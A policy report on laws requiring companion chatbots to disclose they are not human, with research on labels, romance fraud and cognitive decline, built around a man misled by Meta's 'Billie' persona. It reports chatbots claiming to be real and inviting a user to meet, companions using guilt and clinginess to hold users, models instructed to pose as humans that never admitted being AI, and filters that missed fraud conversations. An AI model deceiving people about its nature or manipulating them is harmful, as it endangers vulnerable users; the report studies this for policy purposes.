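| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People dealing directly with an AI system, unless its nature is obvious | At the latest, at the first interaction | National authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

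Most of these rules would have done little for Wongbandue. His correspondence with Billie was so short that a reminder every three hours might never have appeared. Meta already displayed roughly the kind of notice required at the start of a chat, and a company could make that notice comply with New York's law by changing a few words. Only Connecticut's first option would have kept the notice in view, and the operator can choose the second instead.

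### What a chatbot may not claim

Connecticut's law also requires the operator to take "reasonable measures to prohibit and prevent" the companion chatbot from claiming to be human, including when someone asks. Unlike the notice requirement, this duty applies regardless of what a reasonable individual would believe, and it protects adults as well as children. It appears to cover messages like Billie's "I'm REAL."

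Washington has a similar rule, which also starts on 1 January 2027. Connecticut's text has the same reach, although Tobey and colleagues describe Washington as going furthest on this point because several other states' bans on claiming to be human protect only minors. The committee version of the Washington bill, Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, was stricter. It required operators to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human, without mentioning reasonable measures. The enacted law requires reasonable measures, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Models answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so a single false answer would have breached the committee version, whereas under the enacted law a company can defend itself by showing that it trained and tested the model with reasonable care.

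The laws of New York, California and Maine do not forbid a companion chatbot from telling an adult that it is human. Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not explicitly forbid this either, but a provider whose chatbot denies being an AI would struggle to show that it had designed the system to inform people that they are talking to one.

None of the five laws mentions physical claims or meeting invitations. Connecticut's may cover some of them indirectly, because it also requires reasonable measures against any output that "refutes or conflicts with" a disclosure that the companion is not human. A chatbot's claim to have an apartment with a door code, or its offer to come to New Jersey at the weekend, is hard to reconcile with such a disclosure. But an operator could argue that a fictional character can have a fictional apartment without denying that it is software, and no court has yet had to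 choose between these readings. A legislature that wanted to stop chatbots from sending people to addresses would do better to prohibit it explicitly.

The chatbot provisions of the four state laws do not mention cognitively impaired adults either. Connecticut has many further protections, including one against encouraging a user to withhold information from a trusted adult, but they apply only when the operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is under 18. The EU's AI Act comes closer. Under Recital 132, part of its explanatory preamble, providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability when designing the Article 50 notice. This applies only to the extent that the system is meant to interact with such people, which leaves out a flirtatious persona for the general public.

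Congress has not filled these gaps. The main federal bill on companions is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. As introduced, it would require every chatbot to disclose that it is not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes, and would forbid it to claim to be human or to answer deceptively when asked. It would also ban AI companions for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). In May it was awaiting a full Senate vote, according to the law firm Covington, and it does not appear to have had one since.

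Other activity in Washington has concerned children. The House passed an online safety package for them at the end of June 2026, but differences with the Senate left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals, some of them covering chatbots. In *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, Law360 expected the proposals to clash with the House version.

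The newest state laws also focus on minors. In September 2026, California's governor signed bills that, among other things, limit children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). In October, New York restricted twelve categories of companion features for under-18s, including simulated emotions. The commentator Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reads that law as giving every user the child's version until they prove they are an adult. If that is right, the law would also protect cognitively impaired adults, though unintentionally and only until they proved their age.

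### The reasonable person

Three of the four state laws, and Article 50, make disclosure depend in one form or another on whether a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. Without such a condition, companies would have to label products that nobody could misunderstand, and users would learn to ignore the labels. But the condition is based on the risk to a person whose judgment is intact. If that person would not be misled, SB 243 does not require the company to notify an adult, even one who has forgotten what the app is.

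How much this matters depends on the product. A court might well find that Billie would have misled a reasonable person, since she had a check mark and insisted she was real. The duty would then apply, and it would protect him too. The reasonable-person test leaves a wider gap in protection when the company openly sells its companion as an AI. A reasonable person who downloaded it would know what it was, but a user with dementia whose daughter installed it a month ago might not. The company could even argue that its existing small labels keep any reasonable person from being misled, so it owes no clearer notice to the people who overlook them.

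New York avoids the problem by requiring the notice regardless of what anyone believes. Washington also requires operators to disclose in all contexts, and Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) highlights this contrast with California for companies preparing to comply. The drawback is that most users see a notice they do not need. That seems minor for a line of text, but it matters more if repeated reminders do harm, a possibility discussed below.

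Consumer protection law has dealt with this problem for much longer. In a 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, defined a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. This part of the test resembles SB 243, but if a practice affects or targets mainly one group, such as older or terminally ill people, the FTC judges reasonableness from the perspective of an ordinary member of that group. A practice can also be deceptive if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. Fine print may not cure a more prominent misleading claim, so a grey "AI" beneath a persona's name might not protect a company whose chatbot claims to be human.

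An impaired user of a general product still falls partly outside this test. Meta, for example, did not aim Billie at people who had had strokes. In a 1963 decision, *Heinz W. Kirchner*, which the policy statement quotes, the FTC held that an advertiser is not liable for every outlandish misconception among the "foolish or feeble-minded". The wording is dated, but the limit still stands. However, an advertisement goes out to everyone in the same form, while a chatbot composes each message for one person, using what that person has written. The FTC had no reason to consider this difference in 1983. Once Wongbandue had told Billie about his stroke and his confusion, the later messages were arguably directed at a man who had said he was impaired. Nobody seems to have tried this argument in court, and a judge might find it unconvincing, since the software sent similar messages to a reporter.

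The FTC can also act against practices that are unfair but not deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Someone who cannot remember that a companion is software is less able to avoid the injury, so the unfairness standard may suit impaired users better than the deception standard, which depends on what reasonable people believe.

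The EU addresses vulnerability more directly in Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Because an effect is enough, a regulator need not prove that the company intended the distortion. Breaches carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking Article 50.

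If Wongbandue had lived in France, a lawyer for his family could have argued that a man with a disability was persuaded to travel at night and died. The difficulty would be showing that the chatbot "exploits" a disability. A company would say that its persona flirted with everybody and did not take advantage of anyone's impairment in particular, and the journalists' tests would support this. But a chatbot that reads "I had a stroke and I am confused" and keeps arranging a visit is fairly plainly using that confusion, whether or not anyone designed it to. European regulators do not appear to have published a decision that settles whether this counts as exploitation by a companion chatbot.

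An older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, covers some of the same practices. It judges a practice from the standpoint of a vulnerable group if the practice is likely to distort the economic behaviour of only that group and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. The grounds of vulnerability include mental infirmity, age and credulity. The directive concerns decisions about buying, so it would help a user whose companion sold him a subscription more than one whose companion sent him to a station. Still, foreseeability is a useful idea to borrow. Meta may not have intended to attract confused older men, but with billions of users it could have foreseen that some would reply to its chatbots.

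### Complaints and rulings

Courts have said very little so far about chatbots' claims to be human. The closest case is Megan Garcia's suit in Florida against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son in 2024. She alleged, among other things, that the app's characters insisted they were real people, although an on-screen notice said that everything the characters said was made up. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including one for deceptive and unfair trade practices. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. This matters for Connecticut and Washington because a company challenging a ban on claims to be human would probably start by arguing that they are protected speech.

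*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled five wrongful-death lawsuits in January 2026. Garcia's was one of them, so no court has decided whether an accurate disclaimer at the edge of the screen makes up for a chatbot's false claims to be human.

The company later went bankrupt. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy case, asking for protections for children and other consumers in any sale. An investigation by several states had found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states pointed out that the company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, and that a buyer could reverse this. A buyer could also drop any promise a company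 has made about how its personas answer adults, unless a law or court order requires the buyer to keep it.

In January 2025 three organisations filed a complaint with the FTC against Luka, the maker of Replika, alleging deceptive marketing and manipulative design. No public action seems to have followed from it. That September the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta and Character Technologies, to hand over information about their companion products, but most of its questions concerned children and teenagers. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025 for inadequate age checks and for how it handled personal data. In October 2026 Arizona's attorney general announced a lawsuit over what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT's safety (*Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*). None of these cases depends on a chatbot having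 told an adult that it was a person.

### Whether people notice a label

A notice can only work if the user reads it, and research on advertising gives little reason to assume that. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed 242 adults an online news page containing a paid advertisement written as an article and labelled as advertising. Fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. A second experiment tracked readers' eye movements and varied the position of the label. Readers were more likely to recognise the advertisement when the label was in the middle or at the bottom of the article than when it was at the top, as Meta's notice to Wongbandue was. The label at the top was above the point where readers started reading.

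Unlike someone reading an article, a person in a chat looks mostly at the newest message and the box where they type, which is an argument for putting the disclosure notice beside that box.

A second difficulty is that people pay less attention to messages they see often. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains while they viewed computer security warnings over five days. The response to each warning fell as it was repeated and recovered only partly overnight. The decline was smaller for warnings that changed their appearance, and in a three-week field experiment on mobile phones, people also heeded the changing warnings more. Companies could vary the look and wording of their reminders to make users more likely to read them. The statutes allow this but don't require it, and a company that would rather not disturb its users has an incentive to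 show the same inconspicuous sentence each time.

These studies examined warnings from a page or a device, and did not examine people with cognitive impairment. Users of companion chatbots see the label on the same screen as a charming chatbot that may contradict it, so the label would probably not work better than the warnings in these studies.

### Whether knowing weakens attachment

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know they are using an AI but begin to treat it like a human. He thought a reminder would help because it "interrupts that process" of becoming attached. His reasoning assumes that users already know the chatbot is an AI.

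Some experiments partly support him. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard if they believed an AI had written the reply. In nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, Rubin and colleagues (2025) found that people rated the same replies as less empathic when they thought an AI had produced them. Kleinert and colleagues (2026) studied closeness, the feeling most relevant here, in two experiments with 492 participants. An AI presented as human created at least as much closeness as a human partner did. Presenting it as an AI reduced the effect, but participants still came to feel closer to it.

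Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) found no penalty for believing that a conversation partner was a chatbot. They had 98 people talk about their feelings to a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person, but a person wrote the replies in both groups. Talking about emotions helped people as much, and built as much of a relationship, with the supposed chatbot as with the supposed human.

All of these were short encounters between strangers, and participants learned what they were dealing with at the start or soon after. Companion users talk to their chatbots for months. In *Too Human and Not Human Enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 posts from an online forum for users of Replika, who almost certainly knew it was software. Many had become emotionally dependent on it, and some felt that it had needs they had to meet. The posts show that this can happen to people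 who know they are talking to software, as it apparently did to Jonathan Gavalas. A forum attracts the most involved users, so the posts don't show how common it is.

The evidence is consistent with labels making the first few conversations somewhat less warm. It does not support the idea that a written reminder every three hours will weaken an attachment that a user formed while fully aware that the companion is a chatbot.

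Attachment is the wrong measure of the danger in Wongbandue's case, though. He could have stayed fond of Billie and still been safe if he had understood that there was no apartment and no person to visit. A disclosure might have kept him at home even if it left his feelings unchanged. Researchers have mostly measured feelings, and lawmakers like Bores have mostly talked about them, so there is little direct evidence on whether disclosure changes people's belief that there is a real person or place to visit.

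### The argument that reminders can harm

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study the effects of technology on health, argue in *Reminders That Chatbots Are Not Human Are Risky* (2026) that mandatory reminders may do harm. They start from the point just made about Replika, that users commonly know the chatbot is not human and become attached anyway. Knowing this may even encourage users to confide in it, because software will not judge them or gossip. If so, a reminder tells them nothing new and may strengthen the attachment it was meant to weaken.

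They then describe how reminders could hurt users. Someone who turns to a companion because they have nobody else may be comforted by it but also grieve that it is not a person. A reminder in the middle of a painful conversation could make them feel more alone. Their gravest concern is suicide, because a user who has come to think of the companion as living in another reality may respond to a reminder by wanting to leave this one and join it. They want lawmakers to wait for research into when and how to remind people before setting a schedule.

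The argument is plausible, but it rests on users' accounts, related research and a small number of deaths. No trial has compared users who got reminders with users who did not, so the case for reminders is also untested. Because the two predictions conflict and neither has been tested, the details of the duty matter more than a general judgment about it.

One reply is that this argument concerns users who already know they are talking to software. For a user who believes he is writing to a real woman, learning the truth will be more painful the later it happens. Wongbandue might have been hurt to learn in the first few messages that Billie was software, but it is hard to believe that this would have been worse for him than packing a bag to visit her. Since a company often cannot tell which users know, the sensible time for an unprompted disclosure is the beginning, before users become very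 attached. New York's required notice at the start of a session fits that reasoning better than its three-hour reminders do.

Another reply is that a scheduled reminder differs from an answer to a question. The harm that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe comes mainly from telling people something they did not ask about, at a bad moment. It does not justify a chatbot saying yes when someone asks whether it is human. Their criticism therefore applies to the reminders that Connecticut's law requires every three hours, but hardly at all to the same law's rule on claims to be human. During a suicidal crisis, a company can hold back a scheduled reminder and send the referral to help that these laws already require, though the statutes do not expressly exempt it from giving the notice then.

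### Repeated warnings and an older memory

Even if an older user reads and accepts a notice that a chatbot is not human, repeating the notice might also make them more likely to later misremember the chatbot as human. This concern comes from *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, by Skurnik, Yoon, Park and Schwarz (2005).

The researchers showed younger and older adults a series of health claims, such as "aspirin destroys tooth enamel", and told them which were true and which were false. Some claims appeared once and some three times, each time with the same verdict. Half the participants took a memory test after 30 minutes and the other half after three days. After 30 minutes, repetition helped the older adults remember that a false claim was false. After three days, it had the opposite effect. The older adults remembered 28% of the false claims as true if they had seen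 the warning once, and 40% if they had seen it three times. The younger adults showed no such reversal.

Skurnik and colleagues explain this by two kinds of memory, recollection of the circumstances in which a person met a claim, including the label "false", and a feeling that the claim is familiar. Recollection fades faster, particularly in older people, and people tend to take familiar claims for true ones. Every warning repeated the claim and made it more familiar, so people who later forgot the label tended to believe the claim.

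Later work suggests that such outright reversals are less dependable than the 2005 result implies. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017), in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, corrected common myths and tested people again up to three weeks later. People over 65 were worse at holding on to the correction, but they did not generally end up believing the myths more than before. The safer reading of both studies is that an older person's memory of a correction fades, sometimes badly, and that one should be careful about repeating the falsehood while correcting it.

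How far this applies to a chatbot depends on the wording of the notice. A reader who forgets the "not" in "You are not communicating with a human" will remember only the false idea, a risk that "You are chatting with a computer program" avoids. Swire and colleagues also found that affirming a fact changed beliefs more lastingly than denying a myth over one week, though not over three. New York requires the negative statement, California requires both forms, and Connecticut's notice must disclose that the user "is communicating with an artificial intelligence companion". This evidence favors Connecticut's wording, but nobody seems to have tested the three wordings on older users of companion chatbots.

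In one respect, the comparison makes notices look more necessary. Skurnik's participants encountered each false claim at most three times, always with a warning. A companion chatbot's user encounters the persona in every message, so its name, picture and talk of blushing grow familiar with or without notices. Removing the notices would take away the correction and leave that familiarity. The study is therefore a reason to word notices carefully and stop the persona from contradicting them, but a poor reason to have no notices.

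The three-day delay may be the most instructive detail. A notice that stays on the screen helps forgetful users because they don't have to remember it while they are looking at it. But a meeting takes place away from the screen. Wongbandue's wife had hidden his phone on the day he left for New York, so even the best label could have helped him only if he remembered it.

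## How romance fraud makes people believe in someone they have never met

In romance fraud, a criminal fakes a romantic relationship to get money or other benefits. Victims fall in love with someone who does not exist, mostly through written messages, and often keep believing when their relatives object. Wongbandue's wife suspected something similar, that someone was luring him to New York to rob him. No robber was involved, but research on these frauds is still the best available guide to how a person comes to trust a stranger who exists only in a chat.

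The psychologist Monica Whitty developed the account that most later researchers have used. For *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (2013), she interviewed 20 victims aged 38 to 71, typically for three to five hours each. Four had lost no money, and the others had lost between £300 and £240,000. *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* (2015) added 200 posts from an online support group and an interview with an investigator from the UK's Serious Organised Crime Agency. Nearly all of this evidence is what victims remembered after learning the truth, and Whitty had no comparison group of people who had met honest partners online. The stages she identified describe well how the fraud unfolds, but her explanations of why each one works are interpretations.

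### From the profile to the request for money

The fraud starts with a profile on a dating site or social network. The profile has a stolen photograph of someone attractive, a few general details and often a job that inspires trust, such as army officer or doctor. Everyone Whitty interviewed was already hoping to find a partner, and the thin description let them imagine the one they hoped for. Men over 50 heard from women who looked like models and were supposedly under 30. They knew such a match was unlikely but thought it might be genuine.

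Within a week or two, the criminal declares love and asks to move from the dating site to private messages. The declaration gives the victim more to lose before they have checked anything. Contact is constant from then on. One woman received a love poem every morning and chatted for hours every night. Whitty explains the effect as a hyperpersonal relationship, which becomes more intimate online than it would in person because the sender shows only an ideal self and the reader has little else to judge by. Victims told the criminal things they had never told anyone, and realised only later that the criminal had told them much less. Rereading old messages sustained their affection between conversations. Some felt addicted, and worried when an expected message did not come.

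The evidence is mixed on whether criminals swear their victims to secrecy. Earlier research that Whitty cites found that victims of other mass frauds tend to hide the fraud from their families. Her own interviewees, however, often told friends and relatives that they were in love, and a few arranged family events to introduce the new partner. They became isolated mainly through the time they spent in a conversation that nobody else could see. Later in the fraud, some criminals gave victims a reason to keep quiet by telling them that the money involved was partly illegal, so that they feared incriminating themselves if they went to the police.

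Before asking for money, the criminal may request a small gift, such as perfume or a mobile phone. This tests whether the victim will comply. Agreeing also makes the next request harder to refuse, because people like to act consistently with their past actions. If the victim hesitates, the criminal may send a present first. One woman began sending money after she received a huge box of flowers, which also convinced a friend who had doubted the man. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer, 2026), an analysis of 26 manuals written to train scammers, also describes small requests as a test of trust.

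The main request for money usually comes with an emergency and a deadline. One woman had an hour and a half to find £2,500 for "diplomatic seals" on her partner's luggage. Such deadlines leave no time to check facts or ask a friend. Once victims have paid, they are reluctant to accept that the money is gone, and a little more always seems enough to bring the partner home. Supporting characters, such as a lawyer or a doctor who phones from the hospital, seem to confirm the story independently.

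Throughout the relationship, the supposed partner has an excuse for not meeting, such as being a soldier in Iraq or being unable to afford the ticket. People who meet through dating sites normally see each other within weeks, but these excuses give the criminal months to build attachment. Cancelled visits prolong the belief. Whitty compares them to a near miss on a slot machine, which encourages a gambler to continue. One interviewee, Pam, sent money, dressed up and took a £50 taxi to the airport to meet a man who was supposedly coming off the plane in a wheelchair, but nobody came. Micky Small's second appointment, made after ChatGPT had failed to produce her soulmate at the beach, follows much the same pattern.

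### Why victims reject warnings

Most of the people Whitty interviewed said a friend or relative had warned them during the fraud that they were being deceived. They dismissed the warning, even when they heard about similar cases. Whitty attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs. A victim who believes "he loves me" and hears "he is a criminal" can relieve the discomfort by giving up the relationship or by finding fault with the warning, and finding fault is much less painful.

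Many victims were careful enough to ask for proof, and received boarding passes or letters with official logos. One woman thought it strange that an American general would fly from Iraq with a Nigerian airline, and asked him about it. He added a Nigerian ambassador to the story, and she accepted that. Victims tended to take their doubts to the person who had caused them, and they treated every plausible answer as further evidence. Wongbandue also took his doubts to their source when he asked Billie whether she was real. Relatives had not read the messages and could usually offer only a general suspicion.

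Knowing about romance fraud gave people only limited protection. One man saw through a partner in Nigeria who asked for money after two weeks, but he trusted another criminal, supposedly in Romania, who waited more than a year to ask, because the slower fraud did not look like the one he knew. Similarly, Wongbandue's family warned him about robbers, but he had no particular reason to connect that warning with Billie, who had asked him for nothing.

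Some victims went back to the criminal even after the police had told them about the fraud. The criminal might admit the fraud but claim to have fallen in love with the victim, or pose as an African police officer who could recover the money for a fee. Whitty reports that some people grieved more for the relationship than for the money, including some who had mortgaged their homes.

Other victims do not suspect fraud at all. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes an operation that finds and contacts victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. In 2025 agents notified 3,780 people, 78% of whom did not know they were being defrauded. Many of these frauds start on dating apps or with a friendly message, but the FBI does not say how many of the people it notified had a supposed romantic partner. The 78% figure may also not hold for all victims,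 because it covers only people whom agents had identified. The bureau estimates that its warnings saved these victims about $226 million, and it stopped one person from selling a house to invest $500,000. So a warning can work during the fraud, at least when it comes from an authority that has investigated the case.

### How often people report it, and how much they lose

Americans filed 23,159 complaints in 2025 about what the FBI calls confidence and romance fraud. They reported losing $929 million, up from $672 million in 2024. People aged 60 and over accounted for about $584 million of the 2025 losses, or 63%.

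| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 393 | $3.1 million | $7,800 |
| 20–29 | 1,886 | $25.1 million | $13,300 |
| 30–39 | 2,501 | $42.5 million | $17,000 |
| 40–49 | 3,010 | $74.6 million | $24,800 |
| 50–59 | 3,745 | $131.4 million | $35,100 |
| 60 and over | 10,188 | $584.0 million | $57,300 |

Older adults file more complaints and lose more money per complaint. People over 60 who complained had lost, on average, more than four times as much as those in their twenties. The oldest group has more complaints partly because it spans several decades while most of the others span one, but this doesn't explain the difference in average loss.

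Young adults are not generally harder to deceive, though. In sextortion, a criminal obtains sexual images, often by feigning romantic interest, and threatens to publish them. People in their twenties filed 22,061 complaints about it in 2025, compared with 6,121 from people over 60. The younger group lost about $330 on average and the older group about $2,400. Much of this difference may reflect savings, since retired people usually have more money than students. The FBI does not record how many victims had a cognitive impairment.

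Complaint data have other limits. The romance category also includes "grandparent" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. It can leave out romance fraud too, because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. When a supposed lover persuades someone to put money into a fake trading platform, the FBI may count the case as investment fraud, a category with $8.6 billion in reported losses. Some people complain twice, and 1,436 of the romance complaints did not include an age.

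The largest gap in the complaint figures is the victims who never complain. AARP, an American organisation for older people, points out that many are embarrassed or think the money is gone for good. The British reporting centre Action Fraud identified 592 victims of romance fraud in 2011, while a national survey that Whitty helped to run led to an estimate of almost 230,000 victims in Great Britain. The survey was not limited to one year, but the difference is far too large for that to explain. If older and younger victims are not equally willing to report, the comparison by age is also less reliable than it looks.

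### A language model in the criminal's place

Criminals now use language models in romance fraud. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model can build a victim's trust. They studied romance baiting, in which a supposed friend or lover spends weeks gaining a victim's confidence and then recommends a fraudulent investment. They interviewed five victims and 145 people from inside the compounds in Southeast Asia that run many of these frauds. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and 30 held more senior or specialised roles.

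In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and talked to them. The other 13% took the money, laundered it, managed the workers and ran the technology. Insiders from other places described a similar split. Because most of the labour is scripted text conversation, Gressel and colleagues conclude that a language model could take over much of it. They began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages. None knew of a fully automated fraud. Forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models, and managers left the final request for money to their most skilled staff.

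In the week-long experiment, 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, texted two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each. They believed that both partners were human, but one was an AI system instructed to pass as a person. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Both kinds of partner followed the same general plan for building rapport, and the conversations stayed platonic.

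Afterwards, the volunteers' answers to standard questionnaires showed that they trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007, meaning that a difference this large would turn up in about seven of every thousand such experiments if there were no real difference). The AI scored clearly higher on emotional trust and the feeling of connection, but its lead on reliability was too small to rule out chance. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for a fraudulent investment platform. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human partners 18% (about four).

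With so few people, the size of that gap is very uncertain. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. Another ten people had dropped out before the end. Most importantly, the human partners were beginners, not criminals with months of practice, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending one's savings to a stranger. Still, a 2025 model kept up a human identity for a week with people who mostly had university degrees, and got some of them to do what it asked.

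The volunteers' doubts followed the same course as those of fraud victims. One volunteer asked her new friend whether he was using AI to write to her, as she suspected. He said he was typing between work projects, and she believed him. When the AI forgot a volunteer's name, the volunteer accepted its apology for being forgetful. Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one, but Gressel and colleagues attributed this mostly to hindsight.

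The team also tested whether commercial models would admit to being AIs while playing the human character. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 five plain questions, such as "Are you a bot?", repeating each question 20 times. None ever disclosed that it was an AI. The models had instructions to keep up the human persona, and similar instructions had almost the same effect in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Newer models may be better at resisting such instructions.

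Automatic filters did no better. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long trust-building conversations and ran them through moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The tools flagged some, but only for innocent remarks, such as an affectionate joke that one tool classed as harassment. By contrast, Meta's tool caught nearly 98% of simulated tax scams, which contain open threats. Every message in a trust-building conversation looks kind, so a filter that reads one message at a time has nothing harmful to detect. Such a filter would also find nothing harmful in most of what Billie wrote, apart from the address.

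### Fraudster and companion compared

A companion persona can do much of what a romance fraudster does without anyone planning it. The two differ mostly in their purpose and in what happens when the user asks to meet.

| Feature | Romance fraudster | Companion with a human persona |
|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | Declares love within a week or two, to prepare for a request | May flirt from the first messages, because that continues the conversation plausibly |
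| Availability | Writes daily, sometimes with several people sharing the work | Replies at any hour |
| Response to doubt | Sends forged documents or changes the story | May say that it is real, or may disclose that it is an AI |
| Test of compliance | Asks for a small gift or payment | Has no need of one |
| Money | Wants a transfer from the victim | Asks for no transfer, though the company may earn from subscriptions, purchases or advertising |
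| Meeting | Promises one, then usually finds an excuse | May accept or propose one and name a place |

The last row matters most for Wongbandue. Whitty advises people who date online to insist on meeting within a month, and to move on if the other person finds reasons not to. The advice works because most fraudsters cannot appear as the person in the photograph. There are exceptions, such as the women Whitty interviewed who travelled to Ghana, where armed men held them for several days. Most of them still sent money afterwards. But because fraudsters generally avoid meeting, a partner who readily agrees to meet seems honest.

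A companion persona can pass this test with no person behind it, as Billie did when Wongbandue wrote that they should meet first. A fraudster would have had to make excuses to avoid the visit, which might have made Wongbandue suspicious. Billie also never asked for money, which would have reassured him. Checking for the usual signs of romance fraud can therefore mislead someone who is writing to a chatbot, and families and police who do the same may miss the danger.

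### Whether companies profit from holding on to users

Companion chatbots are not built to obtain bank transfers, but companies that earn money from advertising or subscriptions gain when users spend more time in the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested whether this incentive shows in companions' replies when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, the model wrote that it had to go, and two of the researchers classified the companion's reply.

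In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used emotional pressure. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Some replies said the user was leaving too soon, and others implied that the companion would suffer. About 50 of the 1,000 replies described the character restraining the user, for instance by grabbing their arm. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no replies that used emotional pressure.

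Experiments then tested whether this pressure keeps people chatting. Participants talked with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye, and it replied either neutrally or with one of five manipulative messages. All five kept people in the chat longer than the neutral reply did. The most effective was a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. Participants who read it sent 3.6 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 after a neutral reply, and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. Curiosity partly explained the hint's effect, and anger partly explained why people wrote more after each of the five messages, but enjoyment did not explain any of these effects. Three-quarters of the people who replied to a manipulative message repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

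In another experiment, people who read a clingy or controlling message were more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The hint about one more thing did not have this effect. Because the hint was also the most effective tactic, a company that watched only its usage figures and complaints would have good reason to keep it.

This partly supports the claim that companions hold on to their users. Flourish's clean record shows that a company can avoid such replies, but not that the other companies asked for them, since a persona drawn from romantic fiction may turn clingy by itself. The experiments measured an extra minute or so after one conversation, and did not track whether people subscribed or came back the next day. Meta's personas were not in the audit. Commercial pressure could explain why a persona flirts and keeps a conversation going, but Meta had nothing to gain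 from sending a man to an address that did not exist, so the invitation looks more like an accident that nobody had prevented.

### Where the analogy fails

The stages of romance fraud do not predict what a companion chatbot will do, because they follow a fraudster's plan, in which each stage prepares for the next, and a chatbot has no such plan. Wongbandue's conversation with Billie was short and did not include months of grooming. Whitty's work helps explain how he could keep believing in Billie despite his family's warnings, but it would not have led anyone to expect a trip to New York so soon.

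Romance fraud fails if the victim learns who is writing, but many people use companion chatbots knowing they are software, and De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that some feel less lonely as a result. A rule for companion chatbots therefore has to leave room for people who enjoy them without being deceived, a concern that doesn't arise with romance fraud because it has no honest version to preserve.

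Banks can also stop a payment before it arrives. In 2025 the FBI asked them to freeze payments in 3,900 fraud cases of all kinds, and they froze 58% of the money at stake. There is no comparable checkpoint for a person travelling to meet someone, as Wongbandue's family found.

Deception by companion chatbots is easier to prevent, however, because regulators can enforce a disclosure rule against a company, whereas a criminal will ignore one. Researchers on romance fraud have so little influence over the deceivers that they have had to concentrate on teaching potential victims to recognise deception. Chatbot users need not all learn to do this, because the companies responsible can be made to remove the deception.

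## How cognitive decline affects the detection of deception

Until companies stop their chatbots from deceiving people, users have to notice the deception themselves. Noticing it takes several mental abilities, which can weaken separately. A person may lose some of them and still chat fluently, so the family may not realise that anything has changed.

### The abilities needed to doubt a stranger

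A reader needs episodic memory, the memory for particular events, to notice when someone in a chat contradicts what she said earlier. Suppose a woman wrote last week that she lived in Boston, and writes today that her apartment is in Manhattan. The reader could scroll back and compare the messages, but he will only do that if he already suspects something. As his episodic memory weakens, he judges each message more or less on its own, so a person who keeps changing her story seems as consistent as anyone else. He may also forget that somebody has already told him the truth about her.

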